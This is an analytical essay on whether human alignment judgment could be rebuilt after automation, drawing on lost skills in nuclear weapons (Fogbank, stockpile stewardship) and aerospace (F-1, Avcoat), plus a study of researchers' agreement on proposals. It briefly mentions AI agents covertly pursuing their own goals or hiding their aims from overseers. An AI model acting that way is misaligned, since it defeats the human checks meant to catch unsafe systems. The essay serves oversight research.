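# Limits of the weapons and aerospace analogy for regenerating alignment judgment

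## What is the comparison with weapons and aerospace meant to show about alignment?

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to have the aims and behaviour its developers intend, including when nobody can check it. Researchers have no solution they trust for systems much more capable than people, and AI companies increasingly use automated alignment research to look for one. In this research, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) do a large or growing share of the work. This leaves open how much expertise people should build or keep in the meantime. One approach to that question compares alignment with nuclear weapons and rocketry, where programmes lost skills that only their staff had possessed and later had to recover them.

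*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches how an automated alignment programme might run. Developers first build agents that can do experimental work, and confirm that these agents are not covertly pursuing goals of their own. The agents then help gather evidence about the next, more capable generation, which does the same for the generation after it. Each round ends with a safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence into an overall estimate of how likely an AI system is to be safe. Early on, people choose the targets, judge how far results hold outside the experiments, and put the assessment together. Later, the agents propose research directions and increasingly write the assessment, and people end up like a funding body reading reports from its grant-holders.

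The early stage has arrived. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that its model Claude, working autonomously, had trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and privacy violation. Claude found fixes for all ten without degrading the models' capabilities. But a benchmark score is a measurable proxy for alignment, and Anthropic grants in the same report that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) points out that people still have to decide which metrics are worth maximising. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates benchmark design from other experimental work because it is easy to imagine agents automating the other work but not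 benchmark design.

Bowkis and colleagues class working out what a good score implies about a system's real aims as a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one that lacks clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Such tasks call for alignment judgment, the ability to tell which alignment research is worth doing, whether a result is sound, and whether the evidence shows a system is safe. People can try to build that judgment now by training researchers on the problem, or they can wait and leave most of the problem to later AI researchers.

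The case for waiting begins with how few human researchers there are and how slowly they work. If AI labour speeds up the rest of AI development while safety work stays at a human pace, safety work falls behind. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* gives this danger as a reason to automate. Whether human study today still matters much depends on how human and AI work combine. A 2025 essay, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes two possibilities, where H is the human contribution and A is the AI contribution. In the additive model, progress is H + A, so if A grows a thousandfold, H hardly matters. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge what the AI produces, and progress is closer to H × A, so doubling human understanding doubles the yield, however large A becomes.

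The essay leans towards multiplication but gives no measurements to support it. A commenter objected that human supervisors would not be the bottleneck for long, so it would be better to invest in scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The reply was that nobody can say how much risk such methods remove until the underlying science improves. The comparison with weapons and rockets belongs to the multiplicative side of this dispute and adds the worry, missing from the formula, that H can go down.

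### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

People can write down, store and copy explicit knowledge, such as a formula or a blueprint. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on through shared practice and that documents do not fully capture. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two Edinburgh researchers, used the example of riding a bicycle in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* They wrote that most people can ride one, few could begin to explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions.

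Some tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian engineers whose uranium centrifuges kept disintegrating. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and the traces of sweat they left were enough to unbalance a machine turning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. Discovering this took trial and error, probably over weeks, but the remedy, wearing fabric gloves, is easy to write down. A field can preserve this kind of knowledge by recording it before its people leave, but it cannot preserve a sense of balance that way.

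*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is the classic study of how such knowledge spreads. It concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff transfers. The source needed to have built the laser, and Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

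Collins explained one cause of failure in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A builder working from the circuit diagram would stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. The lead's inductance was then too high, and the laser would not fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode, and built one too. Visitors could also pick up wrong ideas. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and a British group found the job impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Much of what the practised builders knew was which details mattered, and that is close to what alignment judgment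 has to supply.

Collins's laser study does not prove that written instructions can never be enough. Secrecy explains some of the failures that seem to be due to tacit knowledge, because the early articles were largely claims to priority and rival laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. Collins thought the case was probably unusually favourable to his thesis, since the field was new and the skill showed in visible apparatus. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians, with a more advanced design. The pattern also appears in psychology, which uses far less hardware. *Replication after Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2026) describes the role of tacit knowledge when psychologists repeat one another's experiments.

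MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to nuclear weapons. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers had Stalin's full backing to copy it, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Making plutonium in a war-wrecked country accounts for part of that time, but the designers also had to develop the technological skills afresh. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, starting again would look more like reinvention than copying. The weapons laboratories take this point seriously, and a magazine from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) stresses mentorship as the way to hand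 on "lessons that can't be found in manuals or databases".

### The argument and its opposite

Written out in steps, the argument from weapons and aerospace to alignment runs as follows:

1. Much technical judgment is tacit, and the people who practise a field hold it.
2. It fades when practice stops, as those people forget, retire or die without successors.
3. Regaining it takes years, even when the documents survive.
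4. Alignment judgment is of this kind.
5. So people who wait may be unable to direct or check AI researchers when they need to.

The laser and the Soviet bomb support step 1. They give little direct support to steps 2 and 3, because the British laboratories and the Soviet designers had never had the skill, so they could not have lost it. The usual examples for loss and recovery are Fogbank, a classified warhead material that the United States had to relearn how to make, and the weapons designers who could no longer test their designs once American nuclear testing ended in 1992. Since the 1990s the country has relied on stockpile stewardship, a programme that certifies its nuclear weapons using simulation, inspection and old test data instead of new nuclear tests.

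The history offers no evidence on step 4, and most of the dispute is about whether that step is true. Step 2 also has to be adapted to alignment, because alignment researchers are unlikely to all stop work on a particular day. On the path that Bowkis and colleagues describe, they would gradually move from doing research to reviewing it, and the weapons record doesn't show whether reviewing is the kind of practice that maintains a skill. The conclusion also assumes that a human will need to do the checking.

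One could accept the first three steps and draw the opposite conclusion. The United States did make Fogbank again, and its laboratories still certify the arsenal. The lost skills mostly came back once someone needed them and paid for them. If alignment judgment behaves the same way, we know how to repair the harm from letting it lapse and can wait until it is needed to do so. The people and money that would go into preserving it might then do more good elsewhere.

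Both readings rest on the same events but differ over what happens while a skill is missing. A warhead programme that is short of a skill runs late and over budget, whereas a shortage of alignment judgment could cause harm before anyone notices the shortage. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anybody catches the error. The optimistic reading therefore requires that the judgment be recovered before the decisions that depend on it are made.

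Regeneration also requires that the field once had the expertise and then lost it. Forming an expertise for the first time is a different job. A team relearning an old process knows that the process is possible. It usually has records, and it may have a surviving sample to compare with its own product and a few retired staff to consult. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had none of these, and its physicists misjudged the size of the task. Edward Teller recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised him against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

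Alignment may be closer to the Manhattan Project's position than to Fogbank's. Bowkis and colleagues hold that at any given moment alignment research could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect, and that researchers might be unable to tell which. If so, alignment judgment in the full sense does not exist yet. This weakens the warning, because the field cannot lose judgment it has never had. But the warning needs only a small change of wording, since people who never acquire judgment are no better placed to check AI researchers than people who have lost it. The lack of existing judgment weakens the reassurance more, because past recoveries are weak evidence of how long it would take to develop judgment for the first time, or whether the attempt would succeed.

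### What the comparison has to share with alignment

Philosophers call the familiar case in an analogy the source and the case under discussion the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that counting resemblances between the two is a poor guide to whether a conclusion about the source also holds for the target, since many similarities and differences are irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions instead. In the source, the features that the two cases share must be clearly connected to the further feature that the argument attributes to the target. There must also be no critical disanalogy, meaning a known difference that would break that connection. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat by analogy with the flow of a fluid, which is conserved as it flows. According to the philosopher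 Mary Hesse, the analogy stopped being acceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved.

In weapons and aerospace, people stopped practicing a skill, and regaining it was slow and costly. A difference between those fields and alignment matters to the comparison if it changes how much skill there is to lose, how fast it comes back, or what happens in between. It does not matter in itself that warheads are metal and AI models are software, but four differences seem able to change at least one of these things.

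Weapons laboratories had decades of practice when testing ended, while alignment is a young field that may have accumulated little craft. Alignment also lacks ground-truth tests, whose outcomes show directly whether a judgment was right, as a nuclear test or an engine firing does. Builders of the TEA laser could see that it worked when its beam made the laboratory wall smoke, but alignment researchers have to work with proxies.

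Alignment also differs in how people could be taught. No weapons or rocket programme had an AI tutor, meaning an AI system set up to teach a person rather than do the task for them. Such tutors might shorten the years in step 3 considerably, but they might also produce experts who judge well only with the AI at hand, so the measure should be unaided performance, or how well a person does once the help is taken away. Alignment also has a deadline, set by the pace of AI development, and the same progress that might speed up the teaching brings that deadline closer. MacKenzie and Spinardi could describe rebuilding a lost skill as slow and hard without having to ask whether there would be enough time to do it.

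## What did weapons and rocket programmes lose, and how did they get it back?

The United States carried out its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Congress had cut off funding for more tests, and the design laboratories left half-finished experiments in the Nevada desert. They still had to vouch for the country's warheads every year. Few technical communities have lost their main form of practice so abruptly, or had so many social scientists study the loss.

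### The uninvention thesis

Since the 1950s, supporters of a nuclear test ban had hoped, and opponents had feared, that without tests designers would gradually lose the ability to develop new weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi turned this idea into a thesis about knowledge, in a study that also appears in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*. They accepted the common assumption that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented, but only for explicit knowledge, much of which is permanently public. They argued that tacit knowledge could be lost, and that after a long halt, perhaps two generations, later designers would have to reinvent the weapons.

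Their evidence came from the wartime history of Los Alamos, the record of how weapons programmes spread to other countries, and interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories.

The physicists at first greatly underestimated how many people the wartime work would need. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

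Britain's bomb programme suggests that written instructions were not enough to make later programmes much quicker. Britain had better help than the Soviet designers did. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them compiled a manual from memory when the Americans ended the collaboration in 1946. The British still took five years to produce their first bomb, longer than the Manhattan Project took. In 1944 planners had imagined a post-war atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon.

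Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a case where no national border separated the new laboratory from the experienced one. When it opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had designed a weapon, and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore's first three tests were failures or disappointments, and it had no success until March 1955, partly because it had chosen to try something different from what Los Alamos had done.

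Some evidence points the other way. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every foreign programme's first test worked, even in countries that had no significant contact with earlier designers. We also can't tell how many years each programme spent acquiring judgment, because each had to build an industry to make its nuclear material as well as design a weapon. The British programme also had to compete with other parts of the state for skilled staff. I think the record is good evidence that documents did not make the job easy, but it doesn't show how many years acquiring judgment takes.

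MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their own thesis, noting that people rebuilding a lost technology know it can be done and so where to put their effort, and that neighbouring industries such as civil nuclear power keep some of the relevant skills alive. Later work has made uninvention look more like a project than an accident. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people.

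### What the designers were afraid of losing

The interviews bear most directly on alignment because they concern judgment more than manufacture. Designers used simulation programs, which they called codes, with between 100,000 and a million lines. The physics behind the codes was mostly uncontroversial, but the codes were approximations. Designers compared the codes' predictions with measurements from nuclear tests and adjusted the codes to fit. They considered a prediction within 25 per cent of the result pretty good.

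Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. A test mostly measured the combined effect of everything that happened during the explosion, so several different models could fit the same result. A model that fitted could still be badly wrong in other circumstances, and the designers did not know which ones.

Experienced designers had a feel for which parts of a code to trust. One tried to put all of it into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic." Younger designers learned by taking their simulation results to colleagues who had been through tests and seeing what those colleagues doubted. Interviewees estimated that a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

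The end of testing worried weapons designers because it threatened their knowledge of where the simulation codes failed. They had gained that knowledge by committing to a prediction and then watching a test contradict it. The codes would survive as files, and later computers would run them faster, but the designers' successors might trust the results more with less reason to. Nuclear tests were an imperfect check on predictions because the measurements had their own errors, but alignment researchers lack even an imperfect check of that kind.

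These claims call for some scepticism, because many weapons scientists were campaigning against a test ban at the time and had good reason to call their judgment irreplaceable. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised this problem, but replied that the role of tacit knowledge wasn't denied even by the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban, or by the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes. I think this is reasonable evidence that the judgment existed, but it tells us less about how much worse certification would become without it.

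The experience was concentrated in a few people. Fialka (2000), in *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, reported that John Richter, who had retired from Los Alamos three years earlier, could claim 42 built and tested warheads, compared with 45 for China's entire programme.

### How the laboratories replaced testing

Under the old system, the laboratories designed a weapon, tested it, and passed it on for production. In 1999 John Browne, then director of Los Alamos, described stockpile stewardship as a sequence of surveillance, evaluation, and response. Staff inspect weapons from the stockpile for signs of ageing, then judge whether a change matters, with help from experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. If it does, the production plants replace the affected parts, and the laboratories certify that the weapon will still work. The refurbishment programme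 began in January 1996 and is meant to add 20 to 30 years to a weapon's life, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. An anthropologist studying the workplace from 1997 found weapons staff joking that they were relics and dinosaurs. Yet McNamara (2006), in *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, a report for Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, concluded that the uninvention thesis had underestimated Los Alamos. Nearly fifteen years after testing stopped, many of the most experienced people had left, but the programmes were "remarkably healthy" and nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the arsenal.

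Her explanation starts with the number of people needed for a test. Preparing one could take several years and hundreds of staff, including physicists, machinists, geologists, drillers and crane operators, and no individual ever understood all of it. On this view, a retirement does not remove the knowledge, because the knowledge was in the way the group worked. The laboratories had to find new shared work that would draw newcomers in, and stewardship supplied it. The sociologist Benjamin Sims argued similarly in 2007 that knowledge of the weapons was spread over many specialties and changed form instead of vanishing, and that the surveillance of ageing weapons became a craft in its own right.

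McNamara was therefore doubtful about archives. The laboratories had scanned documents and filmed veterans talking, but a memo written to prepare for a test loses much of its meaning once nobody is preparing for tests. She watched one retiree annotate data from the 1980s because a newcomer would not know to allow for the many things that could have distorted the readings. He told her that this knowledge was "all in my head."

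She thought more highly of a course called TITANS, which senior designers set up in the late 1990s to train newcomers. Students finished by defending a thesis before senior designers, and the lectures mixed physics with stories of old failures and rescues. One young designer on the course told her that he was "learning the lore".

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did fieldwork at Livermore, was more pessimistic about training without tests. His 2005 essay *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* follows weapons science through three generations. The founders invented the field, their successors learned it by designing and testing weapons under them, and the third generation has had to learn largely through simulation. He called this process involution, in which a field's methods grow more elaborate while the room for new work shrinks.

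These accounts answer the claim that the knowledge would disappear, but they are much weaker against what the designers actually feared. McNamara considers the community healthy because the laboratories had money, recruits, a sense of purpose and the trust of politicians, but a community could have all of these while its judgment was getting worse. A senior designer she calls Robert said that weapons design had never had an equivalent of the bar exam because nuclear tests had sorted out who was good. He asked, "Now who certifies the experts, and in the future, who will certify their replacements?"

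Since about 2000, the laboratories have responded by developing formal methods for estimating how much margin a weapon has against failure and how uncertain that estimate is. These methods are valuable because they make people look for gaps in their understanding, but people still need judgment to decide whether they have found all the gaps.

Training is still slow. In the spring 2026 issue of Los Alamos National Laboratory's national security magazine, the physicist Leslie Sherrill says that people in weapons design physics need 5 to 10 years to become truly productive. Designers gave MacKenzie and Spinardi almost the same estimate for the 1980s, before three decades of archives and faster computers. TITANS, originally a two-year course, now lasts three years, and its 10 to 15 students spend up to 20 hours a week on it.

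Looking things up has become much easier. The laboratory has recorded more than 100 videos of experienced staff and launched Terrier, an AI search tool that covers more than two million classified documents. Its manager estimates that cataloguing them by hand would have taken one person about 2,000 years. A tailored package of online material saves an estimated 55 hours of searching for each engineer who joins the team on the W93, the first new American warhead in nearly 30 years. That is very little compared with 5 to 10 years. Ron Cosimi, a retired director of nuclear tests, says in the same issue that knowledge used to pass from one brain to another, "and now a lot of it is gone."

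### Fogbank

Fogbank, the material that the United States had to relearn how to make, is used in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. Its composition and exact function are not public, but GAO has described the history of the failure in some detail.

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. The production facilities shut down in the 1990s, and the plant later dismantled all but a small pilot line. By 2000, when the W76 refurbishment began, almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, knew this and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks.

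NNSA made a sensible plan with three parts. It would build a new facility early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise on the pilot line in the meantime, and develop a substitute material in case it couldn't make Fogbank. None of this went as intended. The agency ran the pilot line from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to other warheads, and restored some of it in 2004. The new facility missed its opening date of March 2005 by about a year, which halved the time for relearning. NNSA dropped the substitute almost at once, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. A review of an earlier refurbishment had warned against that assumption.

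In March 2007 the agency found that its final batches were faulty. It declared an emergency effort, "Code Blue", to deliver the first refurbished warhead on time that September, but did not deliver it until September 2008.

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, explained what had gone wrong. The finished product needed an impurity that the old process had carried over from the raw materials, but the original workers had not known this. The modern process removed the impurity. *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, gives the same explanation.

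Veterans could not have passed this knowledge on, because they never had it, and better notes might have missed it too. Continuous production would still have protected the result, since the old recipe worked whether or not anyone understood it. The lack of understanding did no harm for years, and came to light only when production stopped and restarted with cleaner ingredients. By the end of the recovery, the staff understood Fogbank better than the people who first made it.

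The $69 million often quoted as the cost of relearning also covered other work. By GAO's breakdown, $22 million went on solving the production problems and $23 million on the substitute material, which NNSA took up again in 2007. The other $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills while they had no warheads to assemble. The programme slipped by a year, but eight years passed between the first warning and the first refurbished warhead.

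People disagree about whether Fogbank is a case of lost expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, criticising a newspaper article that blamed retiring scientists, said the GAO report showed terrible mismanagement, not a lack of technical skill. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, also thought NNSA had managed Fogbank badly, and by June 2009 he considered the production worries resolved. Nuclear Watch New Mexico noted that advocates of an entirely new warhead had used the episode to argue that old ones could not be maintained. It thought the problem had only needed some emphasis on restarting production.

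They are right about the management. The year lost in opening the facility matches the year lost by the programme almost exactly. But the same GAO report explicitly states that the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make the material, and an all-out effort in 2007 failed to recover it in six months. I think the loss of knowledge created the risk, and poor management determined how serious the consequences were. NNSA had seven years' notice of the problem and still underestimated it, which is worrying for anyone planning to rebuild a skill later.

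Better records do help. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores of most American warheads from 1952 to 1989. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of the plant's reports, notebooks and welding procedures in a Denver vault. Los Alamos now uses the plant's documentation in its production work.

### Three physicists and a paper design

The Nth Country Experiment, a secret exercise that Livermore ran in the 1960s, is the obvious counterexample to the uninvention thesis. The laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no weapons background and access only to unclassified material could produce a credible design. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, it chose three recent PhDs for their ignorance of the subject. They produced a design that the laboratory judged credible.

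This counts against any claim that newcomers can get nowhere without a master to learn from. But the result is limited because nobody built or tested the design, so it doesn't show whether newcomers could do the practical work that had expanded the staff at Los Alamos and in Britain. The three newcomers also worked without expert judgment, but the experiment still relied on experienced weapons scientists, who judged the design credible.

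Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, by contrast, bought specialised equipment and relevant software abroad and searched the open literature thoroughly, yet had no weapon after some fifteen years. An Israeli air raid destroyed its reactor in 1981, which explains part of the delay, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also cite an assessment that the programme's "nuclear Achilles heel" was a lack of skilled people.

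### A rocket engine and a heat shield

Five F-1 engines lifted each Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, and none has flown since 1973. Around 2012, when NASA was considering large new boosters, a group of young engineers at its Marshall Space Flight Center set out to learn how the F-1 worked. NASA still had the drawings, despite a popular story that it had thrown them away, but Lee Hutchinson reported in *Ars Technica* in 2013 that they didn't fully describe the engines. Skilled welders and machinists had built each engine largely by hand and made small adjustments as they went, and much of what they did never reached the official record.

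The engineers therefore worked from the hardware. They took a stored engine apart, scanned the pieces to make computer models, and refurbished the gas generator, which drives the engine's fuel and oxidiser pumps. In January 2013 they fired it successfully on a test stand. People who had never worked on the engine had quickly recovered a real but partial understanding of it. They had fired an original component, not a new copy, and NASA never went on to build a complete new F-1.

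The second case reached flight. Avcoat protected the Apollo capsules on their return to Earth by charring and wearing away. In 2009 NASA chose it for the new Orion capsule and brought it back into production with Textron, which had absorbed the original manufacturer. For Orion's first test flight, in December 2014, technicians filled more than 300,000 honeycomb cells with Avcoat by hand, much as their predecessors had for Apollo, and the heat shield performed well. To save labour, NASA then switched to large blocks of Avcoat bonded to the capsule.

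The block version first flew on Artemis I, an uncrewed trip around the Moon in late 2022. The capsule came back safely, but charred material had broken away in more than 100 places, and NASA had not predicted this with its models. In December 2024, after two years of investigation, the agency announced that gas had built up inside the Avcoat and the pressure had cracked the outer layer. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen, and dipped again, and between the dips the heating was too mild to form the porous char that would have let the gas out. Ground tests before the flight had missed the problem because they used stronger heating, which did form the porous char.

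NASA kept the heat shield already attached to the Artemis II capsule and changed the planned return path to avoid those conditions. For later missions, it changed the manufacturing process to make the Avcoat more evenly permeable.

The remade material worked in 2014 when NASA used it in the old way, so it would be unfair to call this a failure to recover Apollo's knowledge. The trouble came when engineers changed how they applied the material and how the capsule flew, which took them beyond Apollo's experience. Ground tests did not reveal this, and the engineers found out by examining the capsule after it returned.

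### What the recoveries had to work with

The Fogbank and rocket teams had very different amounts of help from written records and veterans, but they all had a physical object to study and some way of finding out that they were wrong. Faulty batches stopped the Fogbank team, and missing char sent NASA back to its laboratories. Stewardship is the exception, because nobody has set off one of the warheads to test whether the past three decades of judgment were sound. This makes stewardship the closest case to alignment, and the one where it is hardest to establish that judgment has been recovered.

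| Case | Surviving artefacts | Records | Veterans | Pass-or-fail test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead certification without tests | The warheads themselves, open to inspection | Extensive, including data from past nuclear tests | Many at first, and some taught their successors; fewer each year | None for a complete weapon since 1992; experiments on parts of the problem | No break in the work; 5 to 10 years to train a designer |
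| Fogbank | A pilot line, and old warheads still in service | Few | Almost none left on the staff | Yes: a batch met its requirements or it didn't | 8 years from the start of the programme to the first refurbished warhead |
| F-1 engine | Complete engines in storage | Drawings, but not the builders' adjustments | New engineers did the work | Yes, but used only on the gas generator | Component fired 40 years after the last flight; no new engine built |
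| Avcoat heat shield | Apollo capsules that had flown | The Apollo formula and flight experience | A successor to the original manufacturer | Yes in flight; ground tests missed the fault | 5 years from selection to first flight; 2 more to explain the 2022 damage |

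## Is there yet an alignment craft that could be lost?

American weapons designers had 47 years of nuclear tests behind them when testing ended. Alignment has been a field for about fifteen years, depending on when one starts counting, and was tiny for most of them. Someone who worked on extreme risks from AI in 2015 guesses that at most 30 people did so then. By 2025, technical AI safety, a somewhat wider field than alignment, had the equivalent of about 600 full-time researchers at 67 organisations, according to one count. The count leaves out academics who split their time between safety and other work, so the true number is probably higher. The count also implies that the field grows by 21 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles in less than four years, so at least half of its researchers have worked in it for less than four years.

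Research fellowships in AI safety will probably turn out between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, three or four times the 2025 number, though many of them won't stay in the field. Three leading machine-learning conferences together accepted 9 AI safety papers in 2019, and two of the three had already accepted 999 in 2026.

A small field can still have a well-developed craft. The United States had perhaps fifty good weapons designers in the late 1980s, but newcomers could work beside them for years. Alignment has few people with that much experience to pass on. MATS Research, which runs one of the fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors was holding organisations back.

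### What researchers know that their papers leave out

Alignment researchers usually call the tacit part of their work research taste. Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson define it in *Research Taste* as the intuition that leads researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. It includes choosing a project, knowing which odd result deserves another week of work, and knowing which experiment will be inconclusive whatever the outcome.

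The people MATS Research interviewed treated taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. They put more weight on a reference from a trusted colleague who had worked with a candidate than on credentials, interviews or even publications. Some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. So employers act as if good judgment exists and can't be seen in papers, but this doesn't show that the people they credit with taste choose better research.

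The interviews also revealed a more tangible craft, which is turning safety research into changes to the models that customers use. Some staff at the leading AI companies do this work, and each change has to improve one behaviour without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS Research reports that nobody can study this work from outside the companies and that it requires senior software engineers with years in industry.

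Much of that skill is engineering, though, and the wider AI industry would preserve it even if alignment research stopped, just as civil nuclear power preserves some weapons skills. The industry would also preserve some of the advice that alignment researchers have tried to write down. Raemon and colleagues list several such attempts, including tips on empirical alignment research by Ethan Perez and a research journal by Thomas Kwa. In one of the most popular, Lawrence Chan urges readers to "touch reality as soon as possible" when doing any machine-learning research.

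The part of the craft specific to alignment is narrower. It includes knowing what a result on today's models implies about a later system that might be hiding its aims, and which experiments we could run to learn more about such a system. If researchers share this craft, they should at least tend to agree about which experiments are worth running.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected the most direct evidence on that point in *TASTE*. They needed human judgments as the standard for a benchmark of AI models' research judgment. They started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals in answer. The final set had 45 questions with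 three proposals each, none longer than a page.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5, where 1 meant typical output from a language model and 5 meant the standard of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

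Baig and colleagues took one researcher's preference between two proposals and checked how often the researchers in the other pair shared it. Before discussion, agreement was 53 per cent, against 50 per cent expected by chance. After discussion, it was 68 per cent for judgments the researcher held with strong confidence.

The discussions did not bring the whole group closer together. Afterwards, agreement with the other pair was 49 per cent overall, and between 42 and 46 per cent where confidence was weak or medium. Strong confidence was also rare. One of the ten researchers contributed 30 of the 58 strong-confidence preferences after discussion and three contributed none, so the 68 per cent depends heavily on one person.

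For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would pick the same winner 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60 per cent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to give too much credit to the one that answered it most directly, although the instructions told them not to.

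The filter used only the first researcher's scores and confidence, so the team did not reach 77 per cent by selecting pairs on which people happened to agree. But a few proposals account for much of the result. Four of the 135 proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs, and the estimate ranged from 70 to 82 per cent when the team varied which of those pairs it kept.

The 77 per cent figure measures only how often the researchers agreed. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which research proved useful, so the researchers could agree and be wrong. The study also covers only one part of alignment judgment, deciding what research is worth doing. A safety assessment depends most on judging whether a finished result is sound and whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe, and the study leaves open whether the same people would agree on those questions.

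### Why the researchers disagreed

The researchers seem to share some sense of which proposals are clearly good and which are clearly weak, because they agreed more often than chance when they were more confident or scored the proposals further apart. If they had almost no craft in common, agreement should have stayed near chance even then. But they had only weak or medium confidence in more than four-fifths of the comparisons, and in those, one researcher's view didn't help predict another's.

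The preferences the researchers did share may partly reflect knowledge of the literature. Baig and colleagues had AI models compare the proposals for importance, tractability and novelty. The researchers' preferences correlated with the models' judgments of novelty (0.36 to 0.51) and hardly at all with their judgments of importance (0.07 to 0.23). The models' judgments of importance may be poor, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, knowledge of what others have already done is mostly explicit, and a newcomer with a good search tool can acquire it.

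Another possibility is that the proposals were too alike to tell apart. An AI pipeline had cut 80 candidates per question down to three, then rewritten each survivor ten times and kept the best version, which must have removed many of the obvious differences. Agreement did rise from 68 to 83 per cent when a confident researcher scored two proposals for the same question at least two points apart, though on fewer than twenty pairs. But when Baig and colleagues asked researchers to compare human-written proposals with AI-written ones, agreement was again about 50 per cent. That result doesn't settle the matter, because the exercise had no discussion stage and the team had forced both kinds of proposal into a similar style.

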